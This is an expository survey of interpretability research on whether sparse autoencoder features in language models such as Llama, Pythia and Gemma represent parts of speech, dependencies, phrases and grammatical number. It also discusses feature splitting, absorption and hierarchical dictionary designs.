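The closed classes average 0.30 and the open classes average 0.29 without interjections, so the scores hardly support their further claim that the closed-class groups are more selective. The two kinds of group differ more clearly in size.

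Many of the overlaps have an obvious linguistic source. Verb and noun features overlap on words like *drink*, which can be either. Features for subordinating conjunctions are active on prepositions, and English uses *after* and *since* as both. Adjective features are often active on nouns, perhaps because the two frequently occur together.

#### Simple sentences

Bondielli and colleagues repeated the test on short sentences built from 160 nouns and 20 verbs, such as *I see the dog*, *There is a dog* and *I walk*. Recall averaged 0.94, but precision was only 0.19, so when a tag's group was active on a word, that tag was right less than one time in five. Together, these figures imply that about five groups were active on each word.

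Part of this is due to word position. Some features are active on whatever comes first in a text. When the researchers put *1.* before a sentence that began with *I*, all the features that had been active on *I* became active on the number instead. Such features cause little trouble in a long text, but in *I walk* they are active on one of only two words.

The groups still responded to the right words. Adding *loyal* to *There is a dog* activated more adjective features, although a few were already active without an adjective.

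### What the classifiers get from the word itself

Bondielli and colleagues trained one classifier on the 498 features alone to test whether the groups together are enough to tell all 17 tags apart. It chose the right tag for 87 percent of words in cross-validation, in which each part of the training text serves in turn as the test. Accuracy fell to 69 percent when they replaced half of the features with random ones from the rest of the dictionary, and to 24 percent when they replaced all of them. This is a lenient comparison, because most features in a large dictionary are rarely active, and for that reason alone a random selection provides little information about most words. Random features that were active as often as the originals would have made a better control.

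The researchers also compared the SAE features with two other inputs. *Macro F1* combines precision and recall for each tag and then averages over the tags, so symbols count as much as nouns:

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Raw activations, layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Token embeddings | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The SAE classifier needed only about an eighth as many inputs as the others, but the classifier that used the same layer's raw activations did better. Some of the information about parts of speech is therefore either in the reconstruction error or in features outside the groups.

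The embedding result matters more for interpreting the features. A classifier given only the embedding of the word (or of its first piece) does as well as one given features from layer 30, after the model has processed the context.

This is less strange given that most English words nearly always have the same part of speech. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, measured how much different vectors reduce uncertainty about a word's part of speech. In English, vectors that ignore context removed 89 percent of the uncertainty, and vectors from BERT, which use the whole sentence, removed 94 percent. Context improved the estimate in only five of the eleven languages they tested. They concluded that part-of-speech tagging is not a very informative test of how much syntax a model encodes.

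#### Random tags

A classifier with thousands of inputs might memorise which tag goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this by giving every word form a random tag that stays the same throughout the corpus, so that *the* might always count as a verb. A classifier can learn these tags only by memorising words. In their test on ELMo, an older language model, a linear classifier reached 97.2 percent accuracy on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones.

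Bondielli and colleagues found that the SAE features gave an accuracy of 0.54 with random tags, compared with 0.88 with the real ones. They conclude that word identity plays only a minor role.

The control shows that the classifier's accuracy does not come from memorising arbitrary pairs of words and tags, but it does not show that the features represent grammatical categories. Suppose a feature is active only on *the*, *a* and *this*. It would help the classifier predict the real tags, which group these words together, but would hardly help with random tags, which separate them. Under the control, this feature would count as evidence for a grammatical category, although it might only detect those three words.

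Pimentel and colleagues raise the related objection that random tags remove all ambiguity from the language, since a word like *love*, which can be a noun or a verb, always gets the same tag. The control therefore leaves out the cases in which a model must use context.

Ambiguous words would be a stricter test. For an earlier release of GUM, Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* lists *work* 100 times as a noun and 50 times as a verb. Always answering "noun" would be right two-thirds of the time, but features would have to respond to context to separate *the work* from *to work*. *That* would be even more useful, because it is a pronoun in *the girls that the teacher sees* and a subordinating conjunction in *the girls said that the teacher sees*. Bondielli and colleagues do not report separate scores for such words.

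### Few features or few words?

There are far more nouns than determiners, which suggests that the 34 noun features are closer to a single abstract "noun" feature than the 11 determiner features are to a "determiner" feature, even though the determiner group is smaller.

An earlier release of GUM contains 17,332 determiners as defined by Universal Dependencies, but only 29 different forms. The articles *the*, *a* and *an* account for 83 percent of the occurrences. Adding *this*, *all*, *that* and *some*, with their plurals, brings the total to just over 95 percent. Six features that each detected a single word and its variants could therefore meet the coverage target, even if none represented what determiners have in common. The actual group has 11 features, more than this word-by-word approach would require.

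Coordinating conjunctions are similar. Universal Dependencies list 17 forms, and lowercase *and* alone accounts for more than two thirds of the tokens.

The controlled sentences are consistent with this reading. When the determiner was always *the*, the same share of the determiner group was active every time. The share varied only in sentences that alternated between *a*, *an* and no determiner. Bondielli and colleagues therefore interpret the differences in group size mainly as differences in how many forms a class has.

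Nouns are a better candidate for abstraction. The earlier release has 6,628 noun forms, and 34 features are enough to cover 95 percent of the nouns in the current one, so most of these features must respond to many different nouns. They could still represent kinds of meaning, such as people or places, as the plural features in Pythia-70M partly do, or a class broader than nouns. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found features of the broader kind in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B. They are active on a large share of all tokens, and their activity is fairly predictable from whether the token is a noun, or more generally a word with a meaning of its own. The verb tag predicted it less well.

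### Other layers and the missing intervention

The main analysis covers one layer, but Bondielli and colleagues repeated much of it at layers 2 and 15:

| | Layer 2 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in all groups | 530 | 501 | 498 |
| Noun group | 12 | 38 | 34 |
| Adposition group | 71 | 35 | 16 |
| Subordinating conjunction group | 7 | 51 | 17 |
| Mean distinctiveness | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

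The total number of features and the accuracy of the compact classifier hardly change across layers, which the researchers take as evidence that the findings hold throughout the model. But the counts for individual parts of speech vary much more. Adpositions need less than a quarter as many features at layer 30 as at layer 2, and subordinating conjunctions need seven times as many at layer 15 as at layer 2. A statement such as "Llama represents nouns with 34 features" is therefore true of only one layer and one dictionary. The study did not test another SAE for the same layer or another language model.

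The layer 30 results are also harder to interpret because activations so close to the output largely serve to predict the next token. A feature for "a noun comes next" would be active on most determiners and many adjectives, so it could enter either group without representing the current word's part of speech. This explanation is less likely at layer 2, where the combined groups supported almost the same accuracy.

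Bondielli and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not show that Llama uses the features. The classifier's weights measure only how well a feature predicts the annotators' tags. Researchers could test whether Llama uses the features by giving it *They want to work* and replacing the values of the verb and noun features at *work* with their values at the same word in *They want the work*. If the model then predicted the kinds of words that follow a noun, it would be using these features to represent the part of speech.

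## Dependency relations and phrases in sparse features

A part of speech belongs to one word, but a dependency joins two words and a phrase can span many. SAE features fit parts of speech best because each feature has a separate activation value at every token. A feature can be active on subjects, or on every word inside a noun phrase, but it can't by itself show which verb a subject belongs to.

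### What one token can show

In *The athlete that the managers like does yoga*, an ideal subject feature would be active on *athlete* and *managers*, and an ideal verb feature on *like* and *does*. Those four activations would be the same if *athlete* were the subject of *like* and *managers* the subject of *does*. Agreement depends on which subject belongs to which verb, and neither feature represents that.

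More specific features, such as "subject of the main clause" and "verb of the main clause", could identify a subject-verb pair, but each further level of embedding would need its own features. A feature at the last word before the verb could also represent "the coming verb has a singular subject", which is enough to choose *does* but doesn't identify which noun is the subject.

Nested phrases raise a similar problem. In *the athlete that the managers like*, the noun phrase *the managers* is inside a larger noun phrase. A feature for "inside a noun phrase" would be active at every word, so it would not show where the inner phrase begins.

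Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, trace the difficulty to addition. If a network represents a scene by adding a duck vector to a capybara vector, a duck on a capybara looks the same as a capybara on a duck. A network could avoid this by multiplying each vector by a different matrix first:

> r = Ax + By

Swapping x and y now changes r. A dictionary trained on such sums would probably contain two duck features, one for each position. Wattenberg and Viégas call these *echo features*. They derive this for an idealised case and leave open whether real networks behave the same way.

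A network could also encode a relation across the vectors of two tokens, so that finding it would require comparing both. An SAE could then reconstruct every token's vector perfectly without any of its features representing the relation. Such a relation could appear, for example, in the pairs of query and key features that determine attention.

### Binding a word to its role

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models combine words and roles in a particular way, as *tensor product representations* (TPRs). A TPR multiplies the vector for each word, the *filler*, by a vector for its role and adds the results:

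> E = Σ_i f_i r_iᵀ

Each product is a matrix. For an example with two words, take *the chef will see the poet* and ignore the verb. Let *chef* be (1, 2) and *poet* (2, −1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). The subject's vector then becomes the first column of E, and the object's vector becomes the second:

| Subject | Object | First column | Second column | Sum of the two words |
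|---|---|---|---|---|
| chef | poet | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | (3, 1) |
| poet | chef | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |

Adding the word vectors gives the same result for both sentences, but the matrices differ. Multiplying E by (1, 0) recovers the first column, and thus the subject. This operation is called *unbinding*. Real role vectors would be less simple, but unbinding works as long as no role vector is a linear combination of the others.

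An SAE feature needs only one more step, which is to take the dot product of the recovered vector with *chef*. This gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 for the first sentence and 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0 for the second, so the result is high only when the chef is the subject. If the model's activation is h = W vec(E) + b, where vec(E) is the matrix written out as one long list, the feature for word f in role j is

> strength = ReLU(fᵀ Ê u_j), where vec(Ê) = W⁺(h − b)

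W⁺ inverts W as closely as possible, and u_j is the unbinding vector. The input to the ReLU is a linear function of h plus a constant, so the whole expression has the form of an ordinary SAE encoder. Zhang and McCoy therefore argue that SAE features can be derived from TPRs. The resulting dictionary has separate entries for "chef as subject" and "chef as object", much like echo features, and does not mark that they share a word.

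### SAEs scored on words in positions

To test this, Zhang and McCoy generated 29,645 sentences of the form *the chef will see the poet*, using 77 occupations and five verbs. They took one vector per sentence from six models. Three were embedding models, which are designed to turn a text into a single vector. The other three were language models, and for these they used the final-layer activation at the full stop.

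They then defined 159 concepts, each pairing a position with a word, such as "subject: actor" or "verb: see", and compared three kinds of SAE. The TopK SAEs were trained without information about the concepts. The supervised SAEs had one feature per concept and an extra training term that pushed each feature towards its concept. For the third kind, they used the formula above to calculate the features from a fitted TPR.

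The score is the probability that a feature is more active on a random sentence with its concept than on a random one without it. Ties count as half, so a feature that is never active scores 50 percent.

| Model | TopK | Supervised | Calculated from TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.6% | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.8% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
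| Qwen3-8B | 94.1% | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 94.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The language models' high TopK scores don't show that every concept has a feature. Zhang and McCoy matched each TopK feature to the concept it fit best on the training sentences and then averaged the scores over features, so several features could match the same concept while others had none.

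Reconstruction quality again predicted interpretability poorly. ModernBERT's TopK SAE explained 98 percent of the variance, slightly more than the supervised SAE, but its features matched the concepts much less closely.

#### How well the role structure fits

The fitted TPRs explained 90 to 94 percent of the variance in the embedding models but only 64 to 74 percent in the language models. In this kind of TPR, each word adds a contribution regardless of the other words, so the remaining variance must come from particular combinations of words or from imperfect training.

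A good fit also doesn't prove that a model uses one vector for *chef* in both roles. The fillers had at least 128 dimensions for only 82 words, so W could fit an unrelated contribution for every pair of word and role.

In a second, more convincing experiment, Zhang and McCoy fitted new TPRs on sentences in which seven nouns never appeared as subjects and seven others never appeared as objects. The TPRs still explained 95 percent of the variance on sentences with the missing combinations, compared with 97 percent on sentences with familiar ones. This would be hard unless the two roles shared information about each noun. The experiment covered only the embedding models.

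These results are correlational, but Zhang and McCoy also ran a causal test on the three language models. They used prompts like *the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the*, where the next word should be *linguist*. Ordinary patching replaces an activation with the one from a prompt about an actor. Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the change from the filler and role vectors. The effects of the two methods correlated above 0.999 across layers and tokens, so the models respond to the calculated change much as they do to the real one. Zhang and McCoy did not edit any SAE features, so the test doesn't show that the models use them.

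The subject is always the first noun, so the sentences also cannot distinguish a feature for the subject from one for the first noun. *Beside the chef, the poet will wait* would distinguish them, because a feature for "chef as first noun" should be active and one for "chef as subject" should not.

The sentences also have only one clause each, so there is no question of which subject goes with which verb. With the same three roles (subject, verb and object), the athlete sentence would have two subjects and two verbs, and E would be the same whichever noun belonged to which verb. To tell these pairings apart, the model would need separate roles for each clause, or some way to put one TPR inside another. Zhang and McCoy leave syntax trees to future work.

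### LinguaLens and syntactic phenomena

Jing, Yao and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for features that match a much wider range of linguistic phenomena in *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models* (2025). They later expanded the project under the name LinguaLens to cover 99 English and 46 Chinese phenomena, with about 50 sentence pairs for each.

Each pair has one sentence that contains the phenomenon and one that does not. At first the researchers used two kinds of contrast. *Minimal pairs* change only the relevant part, which often makes the second sentence ungrammatical, while *counterfactual* sentences stay grammatical. A counterfactual pair for *be* as a linking verb is *My grandmother was a nurse* and *My grandmother worked as a nurse*.

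They score each feature with

> score = 2 · PS · PN / (PS + PN)

PS is the share of sentences with the phenomenon that activate the feature, and PN is the share of sentences without the phenomenon that do not. A feature that is always active has a PN of zero, so it scores zero.

In the first version, the best features scored 94.7 percent for transitive verbs, 94.9 for intransitive verbs, 92.4 for linking verbs, and 100 for both inversion and genitives. In the expanded version, the score for syntax was 82 percent in English and 86 percent in Chinese.

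Three linguists also checked GPT-4o's judgments of whether candidate features matched a phenomenon, and agreed with 279 of the 290. This supports the automatic labelling, but the linguists based their assessments on the same activation patterns as GPT-4o.

These scores apply to whole sentences, not to words or the links between them. A feature for relative clauses can score well by responding to *who* or *which*, without identifying the noun or finding the end of the clause, since LinguaLens defines a relative clause as one that modifies a noun "with a relative word". LinguaLens also seems to have selected and scored features on the same sentences, so any other cue that the positive examples happened to share would raise the score.

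In a further control, the feature for intransitive verbs was active on 74 of 80 sentences with such verbs and on none of the 320 sentences with transitive, ditransitive, linking or modal verbs. This strengthens the evidence for the verb features, but the test doesn't show whether the intransitive feature responds to the missing object. It could still just be detecting particular verbs, such as *sleep* and *arrive*.

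Jing and colleagues place relative clauses and other complex syntax in layers 3 to 8, based on which of their labelled features were most active in each layer for 50 sentences. In the first version, their best features for syntactic phenomena were in layers 17 to 21, so the location seems to depend on the phenomenon and the measure.

#### One causal test

All of this evidence is correlational. Jing and colleagues also tested whether some features influence the text Llama writes, but linking verbs were the only syntactic phenomenon they tested this way. They set the linking-verb feature to zero to suppress these verbs and to 10 to encourage them, and repeated both edits with 25 random features from the same layer. A language model judged which texts had more prominent linking verbs.

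The final score, which combines the two effects after correcting for the random edits, was 22.9 percent for linking verbs. If random edits succeeded half the time and both effects were equally strong, that score would correspond to success rates of about 65 percent for suppression and 61 percent for encouragement.

The feature therefore has a modest causal influence. The judge's instructions emphasised how often and how well a text used verbs such as *be* and *seem*, so a feature that only made these words more likely could do well without helping the model connect a subject to its description. There was no comparable intervention for relative clauses.

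### Dependencies in dense activations

Researchers have had more success recovering dependencies from the model's full activations, with methods that compare two words at a time. The *structural probe* learns a matrix B that makes the distance between two activations match the number of dependency links between the words:

> ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

In the athlete sentence, *athlete* is one link from *does*. *Managers* is three links from *does*, through *like* and *athlete*, although it is closer to *does* in the text than *athlete* is. An algorithm then joins all the words into the tree with the smallest total distance.

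The structural probe finds dependency links but not their types. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) identifies the types by also using the direction of the difference between two activations. Its Polar Probe distinguished dependency types with an AUC of 95 percent (chance is 50 percent), compared with 74 percent for the structural probe and 80 percent for the raw activations.

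These probes make errors that matter for agreement. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested them on BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Accuracy fell as the linked words got farther apart and as the structure got deeper, but hardly depended on how predictable the words were. In sentences like *The mouse by the cat moves*, the noun next to the verb caused errors.

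Even adverbs lowered the probe's accuracy on the subject-verb link, by about 40 percentage points in sentences like *The mouse quickly and silently moves*, where three words separate the subject from the verb. Finlayson and colleagues had found that adverbs barely affected GPT-2's choice of verb. The two studies used different models, but the contrast suggests that a model can get agreement right even where a probe fails to find the dependency.

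Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored the structural probe separately for each dependency label in five models. The probe recovered objects better than subjects. The link between a noun and the verb of its relative clause scored in the lower part of the middle range, and adverbial clauses scored among the worst. The distance between the words and the variety of head words explained most of the variation, while the frequency of a label mattered less.

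All three probe studies are correlational. Their probes are also trained on annotated trees, so they show that the information is available but not how the model divides it into features. No published study seems to have scored SAE features against a full set of dependency labels, as Bondielli and colleagues did for parts of speech. The subject and object features in Pythia's circuits for ambiguous sentences have causal support, but they too describe one word at a time.

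*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) provides causal evidence about the link between a word like *who* and the gap it fills later in the sentence. In *the boy who the man liked*, for example, the gap is the missing object after *liked*. The interventions show that models use partly shared mechanisms for several such constructions, including questions and relative clauses, but they do not identify SAE features that represent the link.

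### Phrases remain almost untested

Researchers have studied constituency even less than dependencies. The noun-phrase number trackers in Gemma come closest to being phrase features with a causal role, but they also encode number, and Marks and colleagues did not compare them with annotated phrases.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* offers a weaker hint. Its descriptions of English features suggest a shift from punctuation, function words and short phrases in layers 0 and 2 to longer phrases and clauses in layers 4 and 8. These descriptions are correlational and mostly concern what the phrases mean. For example, a feature that responds to an idiom may not respond to other phrases with the same structure.

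Standard SAE training may make phrase features harder to find. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) objects that this training treats every token as independent of its neighbours, as do Lubana and colleagues. The paper's method uses token order, but it is motivated by the assumption that meaning extends over long stretches of text while syntax mostly involves nearby words. Agreement across a relative clause is an exception, so a dictionary designed on this assumption might not help with it.

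A direct test would use a treebank that marks where each phrase begins and ends. A noun-phrase feature should be active from the first word of a phrase to the last, regardless of the words in it, and inactive just outside it. Nested phrases would show whether the dictionary also represents nesting depth. For instance, two noun phrases are open at *managers*, but only the outer one is open at *like*.

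## Why sparse dictionaries split and merge grammatical categories

In Pythia-70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov found several plural-noun features with different meanings and very few singular ones. The model may represent number this way. But SAE training rewards sparse reconstructions rather than grammatical categories, so it could also produce this result even if the model has one plural signal for all nouns and an equally strong singular signal.

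### Why frequent combinations get their own feature

Suppose a model represents "plural" as a direction p and "animate" as a direction a, both of length one and at right angles to each other. The activation at *farmers* then contains p + a, and an SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

| Features in the dictionary | Strengths at *farmers* | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|
| p and a | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| (p + a) / √2 | √2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

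Both reconstructions are exact, but the combined feature needs 0.59 less total strength because it points straight along p + a, which is only √2 long.

This assumes that every feature direction has length one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that without this constraint, an SAE could make the penalty arbitrarily small by lengthening the directions and reducing the strengths.

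A combined feature also takes up a dictionary entry. If plural animate nouns make up 1 percent of tokens, the entry saves an average of 0.0059 per token. If they make up 0.01 percent, it saves a hundredth of that, and the entry is probably more useful for another feature. Frequent combinations therefore tend to get their own feature, while rare ones share p and a with other words.

Solinsky and Pakhomov trained TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, but a similar argument applies. The combined feature takes up one of the k places on each token instead of two, so the SAE can use the free place to reduce reconstruction error elsewhere.

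Leask and colleagues illustrate merging with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three colour features and three shape features, and a blue square would activate one of each. A larger dictionary might have nine features, one for each combination, and only one would be active at a time. This can happen even if colour and shape are independent in the model.

Swapping a feature's values, as Solinsky and Pakhomov did, can't reveal whether the feature merges grammatical categories. At *farmers*, the combined feature contributes √2 × 1/√2 = 1 unit of p, which is the whole plural signal, so removing it affects the verb through p just as much as removing a pure plural feature would.

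The feature directions are more informative. If "plural animate" and "plural object" both contain p and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine similarity is 0.5. If their plural signals were unrelated too, it would be near zero. Pythia's features don't fit a clean merger in any case, because the object feature also affects agreement with nouns for people.

### Why the singular can look like the default

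The same kind of reasoning could explain the missing singular features. Suppose a model codes number symmetrically, with +d at plural nouns and −d at singular ones. SAE features cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs one feature for each direction, unless its constant vector b (the bias) already contains one of them. If 30 percent of nouns are plural, the L1 costs are:

| Bias contains | Cost at a singular noun | Cost at a plural noun | Average |
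|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| −d (singular) | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| +d (plural) | 2 | 0 | 1.4 |

With −d in the bias, a singular noun needs no number feature, while a plural noun needs one with a strength of 2, one unit to cancel the bias and one to reach +d. If q is the share of plurals, the average strength is 2q with −d in the bias, 2(1 − q) with +d, and 1 with neither. Marking only the rarer number therefore gives the lowest average. If plurals are rarer, the dictionary would have a plural feature and no singular one, although the model treats the two alike.

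The problem with this argument is that the bias is the same at every token, including verbs and commas. If those tokens have no component along d, the dictionary must cancel −d at each of them, and the saving disappears unless singular nouns make up more than half of all tokens.

A general noun feature could take over the role of the bias, because it is active only where number matters. Suppose plural nouns have the activation n + d and singular nouns have n − d, where n is a noun direction of length one at right angles to d. With separate features for n, +d and −d, the sparsity penalty is 2 at every noun. If the noun feature points along n − d instead, the penalty is √2 for a singular noun and √2 + 2 for a plural one. If a fraction q of nouns are plural, the average penalty is √2 + 2q, which is below 2 when q is less than about 29 percent.

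Using separate singular and plural features for each kind of noun would lower the sparsity penalty further, to √2 per noun. But 50 kinds of noun would then need 100 features, compared with 51 if each has one feature and they all share a plural feature. Default marking is therefore most likely when the dictionary is too small to split every kind of noun by number.

Under TopK, only the number of active features matters. If the noun feature includes −d, a singular noun activates one feature and a plural noun activates two, for an average of 1 + q. This is always less than the two that separate features would need, so the argument holds for TopK without the 29 percent limit.

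Experiments on artificial data support one step of this reasoning. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single feature on data containing two independent properties. The feature learned one property, and the bias picked up the other at a strength of 0.2, matching its frequency. A bias can therefore absorb a direction that has no feature, but here it absorbed only the average. For the symmetric number code with 30 percent plurals, that average would be −0.4d, which is between zero and the singular value.

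#### Signed dictionaries

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show that the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK designs all rule out negative strengths. Their alternative keeps the k strengths with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. In one example, a single feature is positive on *man* and negative on *woman*. Such a dictionary could represent number with one feature whose sign distinguishes singular from plural.

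It is not certain that it would. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained another kind of signed dictionary on Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. Depending on the model and the location within it, between 4 and 77 percent of features had enough positive and negative activations to measure each side separately. In a blinded check, however, an annotator could rarely identify the two sides as having opposite meanings. In interventions, a single signed feature could push the output in either direction, whereas a pair of "opposite" ordinary features did not.

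Signed dictionaries are not always more accurate than unsigned ones. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that AbsTopK, a signed method, reduced reconstruction error by 30 to 40 percent on some artificial data but increased it on activations from both real models tested. Signed dictionaries also have a bias, so a feature strength of zero may not be the model's neutral point.

#### A test on the raw activations

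An experiment without a dictionary could settle whether the model itself represents the singular as the default. The number direction is the average difference in activations between pairs such as *teacher* and *teachers*. Tokens without number, such as adverbs, should lie midway between singular and plural nouns along this direction if the code is symmetric, and at the singular end if only the plural is marked.

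Position along the number direction doesn't show what the model uses. To test this, researchers could take a singular subject, change only its component along that direction to the value found on adverbs, and measure the preference for *is* over *are*. The preference should weaken if the code is symmetric, because the change removes the singular signal, but stay the same if the singular is unmarked, because there is no signal to remove. Later layers are nonlinear, so it would be worth trying several intermediate values.

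The plural neurons in Pythia-1B are consistent with an unmarked singular, because one of them averaged about −0.1 on both singular nouns and non-nouns. But their activation function, GELU, never goes below about −0.17, so the neuron could look one-sided even if its input were symmetric.

### Splitting and absorption

*Feature splitting* occurs when a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger one. For example, a plural-noun feature might split into one feature for people and another for objects, which together still cover all plural nouns.

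In *feature absorption*, which is harder to notice, the broad feature remains but is inactive on some of the words it should cover. A feature might be active on *teachers*, *lamps* and most other plurals but not on *women*, because a feature for that word already contains the plural direction. Anyone who looked only at the examples where the first feature is most active would label it "plural nouns" and miss the exception.

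The cause is the same reduction in L1 penalty as in merging. *Women* is always plural, so its word direction w never occurs without the plural direction p. Separate features for w and p incur a penalty of 2, while a single feature along w + p incurs 1.41 and allows the plural feature to stay inactive on this word. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prove in *A is for Absorption* that whenever a specific property always implies a general one, the L1 penalty falls steadily as the specific feature absorbs more of the general direction, with no loss of accuracy. English number seems especially prone to this, since most plural word forms are always plural.

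#### Evidence from spelling

"A is for Absorption" tests for absorption with the task of naming a word's first letter, where the right answer is known for every token. In a Gemma-2-2B dictionary, feature 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on *short*. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of *short*, was active instead.

Feature 1085 contained only a small component of the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as feature 6510. But it activated about five times as strongly on *short*, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect.

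Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. They also found it in TopK SAEs, both on artificial data and in Llama 3.2 1B. Their count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest.

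Absorption can also be partial. In one artificial example, the specific property appeared without the general one 5 percent of the time. When both were present, the general feature had an activation of 0.67 instead of its usual 1.00. The plural feature might similarly activate less than usual on *data*, which takes a plural verb in some texts and a singular one in others.

#### What this means for agreement circuits

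If features for individual words absorb the plural signal, averaging their effects over sentences can leave them below the threshold for inclusion in a circuit. The circuit then carries less of the number signal than the model uses. Some of these features may still pass the threshold and be labeled with a single word, such as the "mothers" feature in Pythia's relative-clause circuit.

Feature edits could fail for the same reason. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by turning off the feature for the correct letter and turning on the feature for another. This worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Turning off a plural feature might likewise change the verb after *teachers* but not after *women*.

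### No dictionary size is the right one

A larger dictionary might not come closer to the model's true grammatical categories. Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find *canonical* units, a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small.

To test completeness, they compared features by the cosine similarity of their directions. In the dictionary with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest dictionary, which has 768. Adding these 657 to the smallest dictionary reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10 percent, so they carried information it had missed. The other 879 mostly represented the same information as the smallest dictionary in finer detail. Some resembled several of its features, as a "blue square" feature resembles both "blue"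 and "square".

A *meta-SAE* is an SAE trained on the feature directions of another SAE to test whether those features can be broken down. One with 2,304 features, trained on the directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary, used about four of its features to rebuild each direction and explained 55 percent of the variance in the directions. It decomposed an "Einstein" feature, for example, into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original feature from five options 73 percent of the time.

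The same method could test whether Pythia's plural features are mergers. If the features for people, objects and the arts each decomposed into a shared "plural" part and a part for meaning, the dictionary would have combined two things that the model may keep separate.

When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94 percent of the features had a close counterpart, so chance differences between training runs do not explain these results. Size itself changes the features, so a question like "how many plural features does Pythia have?" can be answered only for a specific dictionary. Splitting may also be one reason that no part of speech in Llama-3-8B had a single feature of its own, and merging may contribute to the overlaps between the groups for different tags.

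### Do hierarchical dictionaries help?

#### Matryoshka SAEs

Each nested dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE adds its own error to the training loss:

> L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

where x̂_m uses only the first m features. This makes absorption costly. If the plural feature is among the first few thousand and the *women* feature is not, leaving the plural feature inactive on *women* spoils the smaller reconstructions.

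Bussmann and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 features, about 40 of them active per token. On the first-letter task, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE of the same size. It needed one feature per letter on average, while the ordinary SAE needed three. However, the Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance, 70 percent instead of 72, and took about 50 percent longer to train.

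However, the inner dictionaries are small, which causes a different problem that Chanin and colleagues call *hedging*. If a dictionary has room for only one of two correlated properties, its feature for that property also includes some of the other, because this lowers the average error. A noun feature in a dictionary with no plural feature might contain a weak plural component. If the properties tend to exclude each other, as singular and plural do, the feature includes a negative component of the other property instead. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging decreased as dictionaries grew but was still present at 65,536 features.

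Matryoshka SAEs thus have somewhat less absorption but more hedging. The researchers reduced the problem by giving the inner reconstructions less weight. Cutting the weight by about a quarter at each step inwards gave better results than either a standard Matryoshka SAE or an ordinary SAE on several measures, including splitting, but did not eliminate absorption or hedging. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful features recur across training runs or sparsity levels.

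#### Trees of features

Other designs build the hierarchy into the dictionary. In the *Tree SAE* of Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), a specific feature can be active only if its parent is, so a *women* feature under a plural feature could never replace the plural feature. On GPT-2 Small, the Tree SAE had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and less than TopK SAEs, but many of its features were never active.

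The researchers also found that such a rule doesn't guarantee a meaningful hierarchy. One parent feature responded mainly to expressions of time, such as *weekdays* and *morning*, but it was also weakly active on *Republican* and *Democrat*, so a feature for political words met the rule for being its child. So they also require the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept. Some pairs in their trees still fail this second test.

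*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces an SAE that attaches a small dictionary to each general feature. A dog feature, for example, might have its own dictionary of breeds. In Gemma 2-2B, this SAE gave better reconstructions than a standard TopK SAE, and its features were at least as interpretable.

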